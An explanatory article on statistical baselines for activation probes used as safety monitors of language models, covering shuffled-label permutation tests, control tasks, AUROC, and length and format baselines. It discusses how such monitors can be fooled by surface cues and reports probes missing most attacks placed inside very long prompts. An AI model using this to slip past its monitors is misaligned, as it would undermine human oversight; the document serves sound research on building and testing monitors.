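# Baselines for safety probes: shuffled labels, length, exact phrases and other text-only checks

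## What a probe is and what its accuracy could mean

A probe is a small classifier that takes a language model's internal activations as input. A language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector of some thousands of numbers for each token, and these vectors are the activations. The probe learns from labelled examples to predict a property of the text, or of what the model is about to do, from the vectors alone. Training the probe does not change the model. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced linear probes in 2016 to study what a network's layers encode, and safety researchers have since trained them to flag harmful requests, false statements, deceptive answers and models with a planted backdoor. *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes* (Wu and Wei, 2026) calls such probes a standard tool for monitoring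 language models in real time.

A probe can label 90% of its test examples correctly for several reasons, and the accuracy alone doesn't show which one applies. The harmful prompts in the test set may be longer than the harmless ones, or may contain a few alarming words. Most of the set may be harmless, so that always guessing "harmless" does well. The probe may have enough free parameters to fit noise. Or the model may represent harmfulness in some form that goes beyond these cues. Researchers try to separate these explanations with baselines, which are simpler classifiers given only one of the cues, or no real cue, and tested on the same examples as the probe.

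### From labelled text to a score

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, gives a typical recipe. The training data are the 450 prompts of XSTest, a public test suite with 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests. Tsatsos runs each prompt through the model and records the vectors after one chosen layer. Prompts differ in length and a classifier needs an input of fixed size, so he averages the vectors of the last 8 tokens into a single vector h, a step called pooling. In the models he used, h has between 3,584 and 5,120 coordinates. Some coordinates have much larger values than others and would dominate them, so he then standardises each coordinate by shifting and rescaling it to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across the training set.

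The classifier is a logistic regression. It has one weight per coordinate, collected in a vector w, and an offset b, and its score for a text is

score = w·h + b.

A logistic function turns the score into an estimated probability that the text is unsafe, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), so a score of zero gives a probability of one half. Training selects the w and b that make the labels of the training prompts most probable, with a penalty on large weights. Geometrically, the probe is a flat boundary through activation space, and the score grows with a text's distance from it on the unsafe side.

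Studies vary a good deal in how they pool over tokens and how they choose the layer. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, compare the mean over all tokens, the maximum, the last token alone, and a weighted mean. A maximum over many tokens tends to exceed a maximum over few, so a max-pooled probe can respond to length. Tsatsos picks the layer using training prompts only. Kazei (2026), in *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, reports the best of 29 layers and warns that this inflates the result slightly, since the best of many noisy scores looks good even when there is no signal.

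With several thousand coordinates and 450 examples, some flat boundary nearly always separates the training examples perfectly, even when the labels are random. A probe's score is therefore evidence only if it comes from examples that were not used to fit the probe. Tsatsos also holds out whole groups of prompts that share the same alarming words.

Probes appeal to people who run monitors because the model already computes its activations in order to answer, so a probe adds only one small calculation. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that having a second language model check every conversation could double the bill. Probes also need few labels. Tsatsos speaks of a few hundred, Wu and Wei start their experiments at 32, and Tyagi and Heimersheim study what happens with one to ten examples of the unwanted behaviour. Needing few labels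 is convenient because every new model or new kind of harm calls for a new probe, but it also makes it easier for chance or a quirk of the examples to be mistaken for a finding.

### Accuracy and its alternatives

Take a test set of 1,000 prompts, 50 of them unsafe. *Accuracy* is the share of prompts that a detector labels correctly. A rule that always answers "safe" gets 950 right, for an accuracy of 95%, and catches nothing. In general, if p is the share of unsafe examples, always giving the more common answer scores

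majority-class baseline = max(p, 1 − p).

Now suppose a probe catches 40 of the 50 unsafe prompts and wrongly flags 60 of the 950 safe ones. Its accuracy is 93%, lower than that of the rule that catches nothing. Accuracy on a lopsided test set can therefore rank a useless detector above a useful one.

*Balanced accuracy* corrects this by giving both classes equal weight. It averages the share of unsafe examples that the detector flags and the share of safe examples that it lets through. A detector that always answers "safe" scores (0% + 100%)/2 = 50%, as does one that always answers "unsafe", whatever the class sizes. The probe in the example scores (80% + 93.7%)/2, or about 87%.

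One probe in Kazei's study predicts whether Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, is about to refuse a factual question or answer it wrongly. Of the 549 questions in that comparison, 402 ended in a wrong answer and 147 in a refusal, so always predicting "wrong" would have been right 73.2% of the time. The probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.874, compared with 0.5 for a constant answer, so it was not simply predicting the larger class.

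Both kinds of accuracy depend on the threshold above which the detector flags a text, but *AUROC* (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, often just AUC) does not. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen unsafe example scores higher than a randomly chosen safe one, with ties counted as half. If two unsafe prompts score 0.9 and 0.4 and three safe ones score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1, the unsafe prompt scores higher in five of the six unsafe–safe pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1. These values do not depend on the proportion of unsafe examples, which makes AUROC useful for comparing a probe with a baseline.

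The *detection rate at a fixed false positive rate* is the share of unsafe texts that a detector catches when its threshold is set to wrongly flag, say, 1% of safe texts. It measures performance at the strict thresholds that a monitor needs, which AUROC does not. The two measures can differ widely. Suppose the scores of safe and unsafe texts follow two normal distributions with the same standard deviation and with means d′ standard deviations apart. Then, as Tsatsos derives, AUROC = Φ(d′/√2), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. A threshold that flags 1% of safe texts sits 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, so the detection rate is Φ(d′ − 2.33). An AUROC of 0.90 then corresponds to a detection rate of 30%, 0.95 to 50%, and 0.99 to 83%. Real scores don't follow normal distributions exactly, but a detector with a high AUROC can still miss most attacks at a tolerable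 rate of false alarms.

Some studies report *average precision* instead. It is calculated by ranking all texts from the highest score to the lowest, finding the share of unsafe texts among those ranked so far at each unsafe text, and averaging those shares. In a random ranking, the expected share at any depth equals the share of unsafe texts in the whole set, so that is also the chance level for average precision, though the chance level is slightly higher in small sets. Readers therefore need the class sizes to interpret the figure. An average precision of 0.30 is six times the chance level when 5% of the texts are unsafe, but worse than guessing when half are.

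### Three claims that a score may support

People cite probe scores in support of rather different claims, and the evidence for one does little for the others.

The weakest reading of a probe's accuracy is that the labels are predictable from the activations above chance. Beating the majority-class baseline on held-out examples is initial evidence of this. A shuffled-label control repeats the whole procedure with the labels randomly reassigned, which shows what score the procedure reaches when the labels have no real relation to the activations. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) reports such a control for a probe that identifies which of ten emotions a written description conveys. The real probe reaches 63.6% accuracy, too far above the 10.6% with shuffled training labels and the 10.0% from guessing to be due to luck.

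But the same study trained a classifier on word counts alone, and it reached 54.6%. The probe's accuracy is 53 points above the shuffled control and 9 points above the word-count classifier. Any claim that the activations offer something the words do not has to be based on the 9-point difference.

A model computes its activations from the text, so for a fixed model and a given input they can't contain information about the label that the text lacks, and a skilled enough reader of the text could recompute them. The defensible claim is that a linear classifier on activations finds what a simple classifier on words misses, because the model has already done some of the interpreting. The natural evidence for this is a margin over text, which is the probe's score minus the score of the best text-only baseline on the same test examples. Kazei adopts this as a rule, crediting the activations only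 with the margin over the strongest of four text-side baselines, and only where that margin exceeds the variation between test folds.

The margin by which probes beat text-only baselines varies widely from task to task. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), probes for flattering agreement with the user beat a word-count classifier by 0.01 to 0.08 AUROC. The margin was much larger in *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026), where probes used a safety classifier's internal state to find unsafe items that the classifier had missed. The probes caught between 29% and 81% of these items. A text classifier under the same protocol caught between 7% and 56%, and trailed the probes by at least 21.6 points in all six comparisons. Some data sets leave probes little room to beat a text-only baseline. Wu and Wei scored word counts on 14 public safety data sets and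 got AUROCs between 0.70 and 1.00, and no probe can improve on a score of 1.00.

Whether a probe is worth deploying depends on more than its margin over text-only baselines. Tsatsos's probes beat the best text classifier on XSTest by 0.15 to 0.20 AUROC. But on another data set, at their default threshold, the same probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that merely sounded harmful, which few services would accept. A probe that only ties with a text monitor may still be worth deploying if it is cheaper. *When Do Model Internals Help?* (2026) found competitive detection at a substantially lower marginal cost when probes reused activations that the model had already computed. A probe also has to be tested on the kind of traffic it will monitor. A basic linear probe that Kramár and colleagues tested missed 14% of short attack prompts and 99% of attacks placed inside very long ones.

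When attacks are rare, even a detector with a low false positive rate can flag more harmless requests than harmful ones. If one request in 1,000 is harmful, a detector that catches 80% of harmful requests at a 1% false positive rate flags 80 harmful requests and 999 harmless ones out of 100,000. An AUROC from a balanced test set doesn't show this, so the case for deployment needs a detection rate at a stated false positive rate, an estimate of how common attacks are, and a comparison with the monitor that would otherwise be used.

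A stronger claim than all three is that the model itself uses the information the probe has found. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress in their survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, that a layer can carry information that no later computation uses. Testing for use requires an intervention, such as removing the probe's direction from the activations and checking whether the model's behaviour changes. Neither a test-set score nor a baseline can replace that test. A monitor doesn't need to pass it, because a monitor only has to detect.

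### Which baseline tests which explanation

Each baseline takes one ordinary explanation of a probe's score and measures how far it goes.

| Baseline | What it has to work with | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Majority class | Only the class sizes | One label is so common that a constant answer scores well |
| Shuffled labels | The same activations, with randomly reassigned labels | The probe or the procedure around it fits noise |
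| Length only | The number of characters or tokens | Unsafe texts are simply longer or shorter |
| Phrase check | A hand-written list of exact strings | A few telltale phrases give the label away |
| Text classifier | Word or character counts, with the probe's training labels | The vocabulary as a whole gives the label away |
| Language model as judge | The full text and an instruction | The meaning is plain to any competent reader of the text |

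A related check, the control task, replaces the real labels with random ones that follow a fixed rule and tests whether the probe can succeed by memorising.

Comparing a probe with a baseline is only fair if everything except the input or the labels stays the same. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) runs its shuffled-label and word-based controls with the same data splits, type of classifier and metric as the probe. A baseline with fewer training examples or a less suitable classifier would score lower than the probe for reasons unrelated to activations.

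A strong baseline also doesn't prove that the probe uses the same information. If a length-only classifier scores 0.52 AUROC and the probe scores 0.90, length alone cannot account for the probe's result. But if the length-only classifier scores 0.88, the probe may rely on length or on something else that correlates with length in this data set, and the test set can't distinguish the two. Anyone who claims that the probe does more than detect length then needs further evidence. A probe can also score below the baseline. In one evaluation in *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026), two probes scored below a simple length rule in all 20 runs.

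## Shuffled-label controls and control tasks

With forty test examples and a free choice of layer, a probe can reach an AUROC of 0.7 by chance, even when the activations are unrelated to the labels. Repeating a shuffled-label control many times gives a permutation test, which measures how often this happens. The test assumes that the labels would be interchangeable if they were unrelated to the activations, but it assumes nothing about the distribution of the activation vectors.

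### The permutation test step by step

The test starts with a set of texts, a safe or unsafe label for each, and the model's activations on each text at every layer.

1. Run the whole procedure with the real labels and record the held-out score T.
2. Shuffle the list of labels, so that each text receives a random one. The numbers of safe and unsafe labels stay the same, and so do the activations.
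3. Rerun every step that used the labels, including the choice of layer, the choice of penalty, the fit and the threshold, and record the new held-out score.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with fresh shuffles until there are B shuffled scores.
5. Compute p = (1 + number of shuffled scores at least as high as T) / (1 + B).

If the labels have no relation to the activations, the real labelling is one more random arrangement. T is then equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 scores, so it has a 5% chance of landing in the top 5%. The B shuffled scores form the *null distribution*, the scores to expect when there is no signal.

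The 1 in the numerator and denominator counts the real labelling, which is itself one of the possible arrangements. Because of it, p can't fall below 1/201, or about 0.005, with 200 shuffles, however good the probe is. Getting to 0.001 takes 999 shuffles. This limit matters most when a study tests many probes, because the usual corrections require a smaller p for each. Dividing a 5% error rate equally among 20 probes requires p below 0.0025 for each one, which is impossible with 200 shuffles. The estimate is also imprecise. Near 0.05, 200 shuffles give a standard error of about 0.015, so 0.04 and 0.06 are hard to tell apart.

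A weak probe can have a small p-value. With 5,000 safe and 5,000 unsafe test examples, an AUROC of 0.52 is about three and a half standard deviations above chance, but a probe with that score is too weak to deploy as a monitor. Papers that report the p-value should therefore also report the real score and the mean and spread of the shuffled scores.

### What chance looks like

Readers tend to compare accuracy with 50%, which is often the wrong figure. Let s be the share of unsafe examples and f the share that a detector flags. If it flags at random, its expected accuracy is

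s·f + (1 − s)·(1 − f).

If 30% of the examples are unsafe and the probe flags 30% at random, its expected accuracy is 0.09 + 0.49, or 58%. If it flags nothing, its accuracy is 70%, the majority-class baseline. A probe trained on shuffled labels can score anywhere between these two values, depending on how strongly the regularization penalty pushes it towards the more common answer. The shuffled runs give the right comparison without this calculation, since they use the same class sizes and fitting procedure as the real probe.

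For AUROC, chance is 0.5 whatever the class sizes, but the spread around 0.5 does depend on them. If a detector's scores have no relation to the labels and contain no ties, the standard deviation of AUROC over random labellings of n1 unsafe and n0 safe examples is

√((n1 + n0 + 1) / (12·n1·n0)).

| Unsafe / safe test examples | Standard deviation by chance | AUROC that luck exceeds 5% of the time |
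|---|---|---|
| 20 / 20 | 0.09 | 0.65 |
| 5 / 995 | 0.13 | 0.71 |
| 50 / 950 | 0.04 | 0.57 |
| 200 / 250 | 0.03 | 0.55 |

The noise in AUROC depends mostly on the size of the smaller class. A test set of 1,000 texts with only 5 unsafe ones gives a noisier AUROC than 40 texts split evenly. When safe examples are plentiful, the spread approaches 1/√(12·n1), where n1 is the number of unsafe examples, and adding more safe ones hardly reduces it.

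The formula describes one fixed detector on fresh examples. Results from cross-validation, which trains several probes on overlapping data and pools their scores, usually spread more widely, and searching over layers shifts the whole distribution upwards. The formula is therefore useful as a quick plausibility check before running any shuffles, but it can't replace them.

### Everything that used the labels belongs in the null

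Kazei reports the score from the best of 29 layers, and picking the best layer this way inflates the score. If no layer carried any signal and the 29 scores were independent, the chance that at least one would pass a 5% test would be 1 − 0.95²⁹, or 77%. On a test set with 20 examples per class, the best score would average about 0.69. Neighbouring layers hold similar vectors, so the true inflation is smaller and hard to calculate.

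The permutation test measures it directly, provided that each shuffle goes through the same search. The researcher shuffles the labels once, trains a probe on every layer with that shuffled list, and keeps the highest score:

T^(b) = max over layers of score(layer, shuffled labels b).

Using the same shuffled labels for every layer preserves the similarity between layers. The best-layer score on the real labels is then compared with the best-layer scores on shuffled labels. If it is compared with the shuffled scores of a single layer instead, the p-value is too small. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, writes out a null of this form for testing whether a language model saw a benchmark's questions during training. The probe in that study is trained to separate suspect questions from comparable ones that the model can't have seen.

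A researcher can avoid the problem by fixing the layer before looking at any scores, or by choosing it on the training examples alone, as Tsatsos does, so that the search doesn't inflate the held-out score. In the second case, the researcher should still repeat the choice within each shuffle, because a different layer will often score best on shuffled labels. The same applies to the penalty, the pooling rule and the threshold if the researcher used the labels to choose among several options.

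A baseline that researchers subtract from the score needs the same care. Braun's final statistic subtracts a baseline estimated by splitting the reference questions in half and measuring how well a probe tells the halves apart. Different splits gave different baselines. In four audits of deliberately contaminated model checkpoints, the baseline's standard deviation was 1.30 to 1.56 times that of the shuffled scores. With the baseline held fixed, one result had p = 0.0075. When Braun added the baseline's variation to the shuffled scores, p rose to 0.0745 and the result was no longer significant. This adjustment is approximate because it assumes independent, roughly normal errors, but treating the baseline as exactly known is plainly worse.

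### Refitting the probe or shuffling only the test labels

A faster version of the test trains the probe once, on the real labels, and then shuffles only the labels of the test examples. This tests only whether this particular probe ranks new examples better than chance. It is valid for a separate test set that the researcher has used only once, and the AUROC formula above gives nearly the same result.

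Shuffling only the test labels can't reveal a fault earlier in the pipeline. Suppose a researcher has 100 examples with 4,000 coordinates each, keeps the 50 coordinates that correlate best with the labels across all 100 examples, and only then splits the data for cross-validation. The test examples have already influenced the choice of coordinates, and with so many to choose from, this procedure can produce an AUROC above 0.9 from random labels. Shuffling all the labels at the start and repeating every step exposes the fault, because the shuffled scores also come out above 0.9. If the researcher shuffles only the test labels, the shuffled scores centre on 0.5 and the effect of the leak looks like a real finding. Braun treats any positive result on random labels as a sign of a leak, usually in the standardisation or in how the folds were built.

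Holding the probe fixed also ignores how much the fit varies from one training sample to the next. Braun measured this in simulations with no real signal, where a test should raise a false alarm in at most 5% of runs. A bootstrap that redraws the test items but keeps the fitted probe raised false alarms in 3.0% to 8.7% of runs, depending on the setting. The permutation test with refitting raised them in 2.0% to 2.5%. Shuffling test labels is a different procedure from the bootstrap, but it also leaves out the variation in the fit.

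Refitting the probe for every shuffle takes a lot of computation. With thirty layers, five folds and eight candidate penalties, each shuffle requires 1,200 fits, so 200 shuffles require 240,000. Braun avoids this by replacing logistic regression with ridge regression, which fits the labels +1 and −1 by least squares with a penalty on large weights. Ridge predictions are linear in the labels, so the held-out scores for all examples are Π·y, where y is the list of labels and Π is a matrix that depends only on the activations, the folds and the penalty. The researcher computes Π once, and each shuffle then requires only one multiplication. With 1,000 items per set and 2,048 coordinates, building the matrix took 6.5 seconds and 2,000 shuffles took 2.4 seconds, compared with a projected 1.9 hours for refitting each time. The shortcut works only while the penalty stays fixed, so a study that tunes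 the penalty needs a separate matrix for each candidate value.

Braun also requires a trial run that would suit most safety data sets. The researcher takes examples from only one class, splits them randomly into two halves, treats the halves as the two classes, and runs the entire protocol. Any difference between the halves is due to chance, so over about twenty repetitions the p-values should spread evenly between 0 and 1. If they cluster near 0, the protocol is faulty.

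### Why a perfect fit to random labels proves nothing

A linear probe can memorise a small data set without any hidden layers. To fit n training texts exactly, training has to find weights w and an offset b such that w·h + b equals +1 for each unsafe text and −1 for each safe one, where h is the text's vector. If h has d coordinates, this gives n equations in d + 1 unknowns. A solution exists for any labels, including random ones, as long as there are at least as many unknowns as equations and no text's vector is redundant. A probe on 3,584 coordinates can therefore separate every possible labelling of 3,585 such texts, and half of all labellings of twice as many.

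A probe fitted to random labels can score above chance on its training texts, but its score falls to chance on held-out texts, so only held-out scores count.

A probe can memorise every training example and still score 0.5 on the test set when labels are shuffled, because the random label of one text carries no information about the random label of another. A shuffled score of 0.5 therefore doesn't show that the probe is too simple to memorise. With real labels, memorisation can help because test texts share words, templates and sources with training texts. A probe that has memorised "this template is usually unsafe" can score higher on test texts that use the template. Measuring that kind of memorisation requires random labels that recur in the test set.

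### Control tasks

Hewitt and Liang (2019) built such labels in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They studied probes that predict a word's part of speech from its vector in ELMo, a 2018 language model, using newspaper text labelled with 45 tags. They worried that a probe might learn to identify individual words and output each one's usual tag, so that a high score would reflect memorisation more than any grammar in the vectors.

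The control task assigns each distinct word in the vocabulary one random tag, drawn roughly in proportion to how common the tags are. Every occurrence of the word carries that tag, so if "dog" is assigned the adverb tag, it is labelled an adverb throughout the training and test text. No language model could have learned this mapping, so the probe can succeed only by identifying each word and memorizing its tag. The best possible score is the share of test words that also occur in the training text, plus lucky guesses on the rest. *Selectivity* is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task.

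A linear probe reached 97.2% accuracy on real tags and 71.2% on control tags, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A probe with one hidden layer of 1,000 units reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The second probe was only 0.1 points more accurate on the real tags, and its control accuracy shows that it could have achieved most of its real-tag accuracy by memorising words, so the small gain is poor evidence about the vectors.

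A second task was to find the word on which each word in a sentence depends grammatically. For the control, a random rule attached each word to itself, to the first word of the sentence or to the last. The probe with one hidden layer scored slightly higher on these random dependencies (93.0%) than on the real ones (92.3%).

Hewitt and Liang then tried to make probes more selective. Drastically shrinking the hidden layer lowered control accuracy from 92.8% to 80.6%, while accuracy on real tags fell by only a tenth of a point. Training on fewer sentences helped with tagging, as did penalising large weights at some settings. Dropout, the most popular remedy at the time, switches off random units during training. It didn't help, and control accuracy rose to 93.4%. The usual practice of regularising until training and test scores agree doesn't solve the problem either, because a probe that memorises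 words already has a small gap between the two.

Selectivity also ranked ELMo's layers differently than accuracy did. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second, 97.2% against 96.6%, and earlier work had taken such gaps as a sign that the first layer represents parts of speech better. But selectivity was higher on the second layer, at 31.4 against 26.0. Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, and that the probe was using it.

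### Objections to control tasks

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) reject much of this reasoning in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They treat probing as estimating how much information a vector holds about a label. Any probe gives a lower bound on that amount, and a better probe gives a tighter bound, so they argue for always using the best probe available, however complex. On this view, asking whether the vector encodes the structure or the probe learned the task poses a false choice.

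Pimentel and colleagues also criticise how the control task is built. A lookup table with no trained weights can solve it as well as any probe, by returning the tag each word had in training and the most common tag for unseen words. In real language, a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb, but the control task removes this ambiguity by giving each word a single tag. Choosing probes for high selectivity therefore amounts to choosing probes that are bad at memorising, and Pimentel and colleagues see no reason to penalise memorisation, since it is a large part of knowing a language.

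Their alternative keeps the real labels and removes context from the input. They compare a probe on the full vectors of BERT, another language model, with a probe on vectors that depend only on the word and not on its sentence. The difference in uncertainty about the label is the gain from context. For parts of speech, the estimated gain was positive in only five of eleven languages, and below 9% in all five when the word vectors came from fastText, a standard set of pretrained vectors. In the other six it was negative. A negative gain is impossible in theory, because the full vector determines the word, but the probes had limited training data and couldn't extract all the information in the vectors.

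The critique is strong against treating selectivity as a measure of information, but it is weaker, at least for monitors, against the worry about memorization that prompted control tasks. Someone who deploys a probe wants to know whether it will work on new traffic, and memorizing which training templates were harmful does not help with that. Pimentel and colleagues concede that researchers who prefer simple probes usually care about how easily a property can be extracted, and that ease of extraction still lacks a rigorous definition. Their negative gains show why ease of extraction matters.

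Another objection to control tasks is that their scores depend on the vectors the probe reads as well as on the probe's own capacity. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022), in *Probing via Prompting*, ran the word-by-word control on GPT-2 and then on a copy of GPT-2 with all its parameters randomly reset. Control accuracy fell from 69.6% to 45.7% for a probe with a hidden layer, and from 48.8% to 35.8% for logistic regression. The probe has to identify a word before it can recall the word's random tag, and the trained model's vectors made identifying it easier.

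The choice of control can reverse a ranking of methods. Li and colleagues tested a prompting method that has no separate classifier. It prepends a sequence of trained vectors to the input and lets GPT-2 itself output the label. Its selectivity was 19.8 points, the lowest of the three methods, compared with 24.4 for the hidden-layer probe and 40.8 for logistic regression. But by the reset-model test, prompting learned the least on its own. It scored 13.1% on real tags, barely above the 12.6% from always guessing the most common tag, while the hidden-layer probe scored 47.9%.

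Hewitt and Liang's figures show the same effect. The linear probe's control accuracy works out to 71.2% on ELMo's first layer and 65.2% on its second, with no change to the probe. On an untrained network that received ELMo's trained word vectors as input, it was 75.7%. So an untrained network can make the control task easier or harder, depending on whether its vectors preserve word identity.

Control tasks are still useful, but for a narrower purpose than originally proposed. On one fixed set of activations, they can compare two kinds of probe, and they give a good reason to prefer the simpler one when both score equally on the real task. A high control score is also a warning that the probe can read the variable to which the random labels were attached and could be relying on it, though it doesn't prove that the probe does. A difference in selectivity between two models or two layers may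 come from the activations as much as from the probe.

### Controls for sequences and groups

Safety probes usually label a whole prompt or each step of a long output, rather than single words. What recurs between training and test data may be a position, a template or a source. Two papers from 2026 adapt the controls to these cases.

Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, study models that write out reasoning steps before they answer. They copy the activation vector of one token in the reasoning into a second run, in which the model has to answer immediately, and label the vector by whether that run gives the correct answer. A probe predicts this label from the vector. Vectors from early in the reasoning lead to correct answers more often than later ones, so the probe might score well just by detecting the token's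 position in the reasoning.

The *origin control* gives all vectors at the same position one random label, drawn so that the overall success rate stays the same. This is the word-by-word control with positions in place of words, and a probe can solve it only by recognising positions. The *within-position control* keeps the real labels but shuffles them among the vectors at each position, separately in each fold. Each position keeps its true success rate, but the successes are randomly assigned to questions. A probe can beat chance on this control only by predicting each position's success rate.

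For Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over 25 reasoning tasks, the real probe reached an AUROC of 0.836, the origin control 0.615 and the within-position control 0.552. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the figures were 0.796, 0.599 and 0.532. The within-position control is the most informative because it measures how much position contributes under the true success rates, which is about 0.03 to 0.05 above chance. The origin control scores higher because its arbitrary labels reward recognising positions more than the real labels do. Qwen's probe failed on one task, causal judgement, where it scored 0.524, below its origin control.

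The within-position result rules out position as the main explanation, but it doesn't rule out other differences between questions. If easy questions succeed more often and share some recognisable feature, the real probe can use that feature, but the control can't because shuffling breaks the feature's link to the labels. A smaller problem is that Mehrafarin and Konstas reuse the penalty they chose for the real probe, so the null doesn't account for that choice. They chose it without the held-out fold, which limits the harm, but a penalty tuned to real labels may not be the best one for random labels, so the control may score slightly lower.

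In *Refit the Probe*, Jiang (2026) uses small networks that read a string of symbols. Each symbol's label is a running quantity, such as the current nesting depth of brackets. Successive labels are strongly related because depth changes by one at a time, so shuffling labels individually would destroy that pattern and produce a null unlike the real data. Jiang instead gives each sequence the complete list of labels from another sequence, which keeps the pattern and breaks only the link to the sequence's own content.

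The control probes scored almost exactly what would be expected from position alone. For bracket depth this was 24%, whereas guessing uniformly among the eleven possible depths would score 9%. A reader who took 9% as chance would have credited the probe with 15 points that come from knowing a symbol's position in the string. The real probes reached 100% on this task, so the choice of baseline didn't affect the conclusion, but it could with a weaker probe.

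The same choices arise with safety data, where one template may produce dozens of prompts and one conversation dozens of labelled turns.

| What the researcher randomises | What stays intact | What the comparison can show |
|---|---|---|
| Each example's label separately | Class sizes | Whether labels are predictable at all, if examples are independent |
| Whole blocks of labels, moved between groups or sequences | The pattern of labels within each block | The same, when examples in a group resemble each other |
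| Labels within each group | Each group's share of unsafe examples | Whether the probe separates examples of the same group |
| One random label per group | The rule that a group shares a label | How well the probe can recognise groups |

The last of these needs groups that appear in both training and test data. Shuffling labels within bands of similar length follows the third pattern, with each band as a group.

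When all prompts from a template share one label, labels should be shuffled by template, and the number of templates limits how small the p-value can be. With six templates, three safe and three unsafe, there are only 20 ways to assign the labels. Swapping all safe and unsafe labels gives a refitted probe the same AUROC, so at least 2 of the 20 assignments match the real score, and p can't fall meaningfully below 0.1 however many prompts each template produces. Shuffling the prompts individually would hide this limit and could give a p-value of 0.001.

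### A label that is a single word

Suppose a researcher wants a probe for refusals and labels 400 replies automatically, counting a reply as a refusal if it contains the word "sorry", which half of them do. The model's activations contain information about the word, so a linear probe can detect it and reaches an AUROC of 0.99 on held-out replies. The researcher then shuffles the labels 1,000 times, refitting the probe and choosing the layer again each time. With 200 replies in each class, the shuffled scores stay close to 0.5 and none comes near 0.99, so p is 1/1001. A control task that assigns one random label to each conversation topic also gives a low score. The probe has passed every test in this section, but a single line of code that searches for "sorry" scores 100%.

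Even when done correctly, randomly shuffling the labels destroys every relation between labels and texts at once, including those with meaning and with a five-letter word. A higher score on the real labels than on shuffled ones therefore shows that some relation existed, but not which one. In Braun's simulations, a permutation test on raw probe accuracy found a difference in 100% of runs when two sets of items differed only in a surface feature, without any memorisation.

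Subtracting a surface baseline's score from the probe's before shuffling doesn't always fix this. In the same simulations, it reduced the false alarm rate to 3% when the baseline and the probe each had 96 features. When the baseline had 1,200 features, the rate returned to 99%, because the larger baseline was harder to fit and its accuracy dropped from 65% to 57%. The probe then beat the baseline without containing any additional information. With shuffled labels, both classifiers score near chance, so the differences between their scores centre on zero and don't account for a poorly fitted baseline.

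A shuffle can show that the word "sorry" could explain the probe's score if the researcher shuffles labels separately among replies that contain the word and replies that don't. Every label in the first group is "refusal", and none in the second group is. Shuffling within each group therefore changes nothing, so all 1,000 shuffled scores equal the real one and p is 1. But the researcher must already suspect the word to set up this test, and could simply search for it instead.

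## Length-only and format baselines

The 400 replies in that example probably differ in length too. A refusal often takes a sentence or two, while a reply that complies may be several paragraphs long, so a program that only counts characters could come close to the probe's score. Length is the easiest cue to measure and doesn't require guessing which words matter, so it is a good first text-only baseline.

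Length can also predict the label when the texts aren't refusals. Many data sets take their unsafe examples from one collection and their safe ones from another, and the collections differ in style. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, started from benchmark questions with a median length of 248 characters and opening messages of real chats with a median of 113. Pairing examples by topic doesn't always remove the difference in length. JailbreakBench pairs each of 100 harmful requests with a harmless one on the same topic. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unread or Unenforced?*, found that the harmful requests still average 86.0 characters and the harmless ones 73.8. Length alone separates the two groups with an AUROC of 0.654, so even a data set with matched topics needs a length baseline.

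### How length reaches the probe

A linear probe can estimate the length of a reply before the model starts writing it. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, recorded the activations of three models at the last token of each prompt and trained a probe to predict the reply's length in tokens. On natural-language question sets, the probe's average error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median. With Llama 3.1 8B on school maths problems, the error was 42.3 tokens, compared with 58.7 for the median and 50.5 for a regression on the prompt's length and vocabulary. A second probe used the activations at every token of the reply to predict how many tokens remained. Its error was 34.5 tokens, while probes trained on shuffled targets had errors of 66.5 or more.

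Merzouk and colleagues' result raises a problem for probes that predict refusal from the prompt, although they didn't study refusals or harmful requests. Such a probe may be predicting a short reply, and a baseline on the prompt's length wouldn't reveal this. Researchers can use the length of the eventual reply as a second baseline, though a monitor that acts before the reply wouldn't have access to it. A high score on this baseline is hard to interpret because a model that refuses also writes less.

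Pooling over tokens can also let in the length of the text that the probe reads. Suppose every prompt contains the same k template tokens, with average vector t, and its other tokens have average vector c. For a prompt of n tokens in total, the mean over all tokens is

h = (k/n)·t + (1 − k/n)·c.

Ten template tokens contribute half of h in a 20-token prompt and a tenth in a 100-token prompt. If t and c differ consistently, a linear probe can detect that proportion and so respond to prompt length. Summing the vectors makes the problem worse because the sum grows with n.

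Max pooling instead tends to give longer prompts higher scores, even when every token is harmless. If a probe's scores on harmless tokens were independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the highest score would average 1.5 over 10 tokens, 2.5 over 100 and 3.2 over 1,000. A threshold chosen on short prompts would flag many long harmless ones. Averaging a fixed number of final tokens, as Tsatsos does, avoids both effects, but the activations at those tokens may still encode the prompt's length.

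### Running the baseline

The researcher measures the length of each text in characters and in the model's tokens, and uses each length as a score. The AUROC is above 0.5 if longer texts tend to be unsafe and below 0.5 if shorter ones do. Reversing the score turns an AUROC of A into 1 − A. The researcher should use the training examples to decide whether to reverse it. With 20 test examples per class, picking the better direction on the test set gives an average AUROC of about 0.57 even when length is irrelevant.

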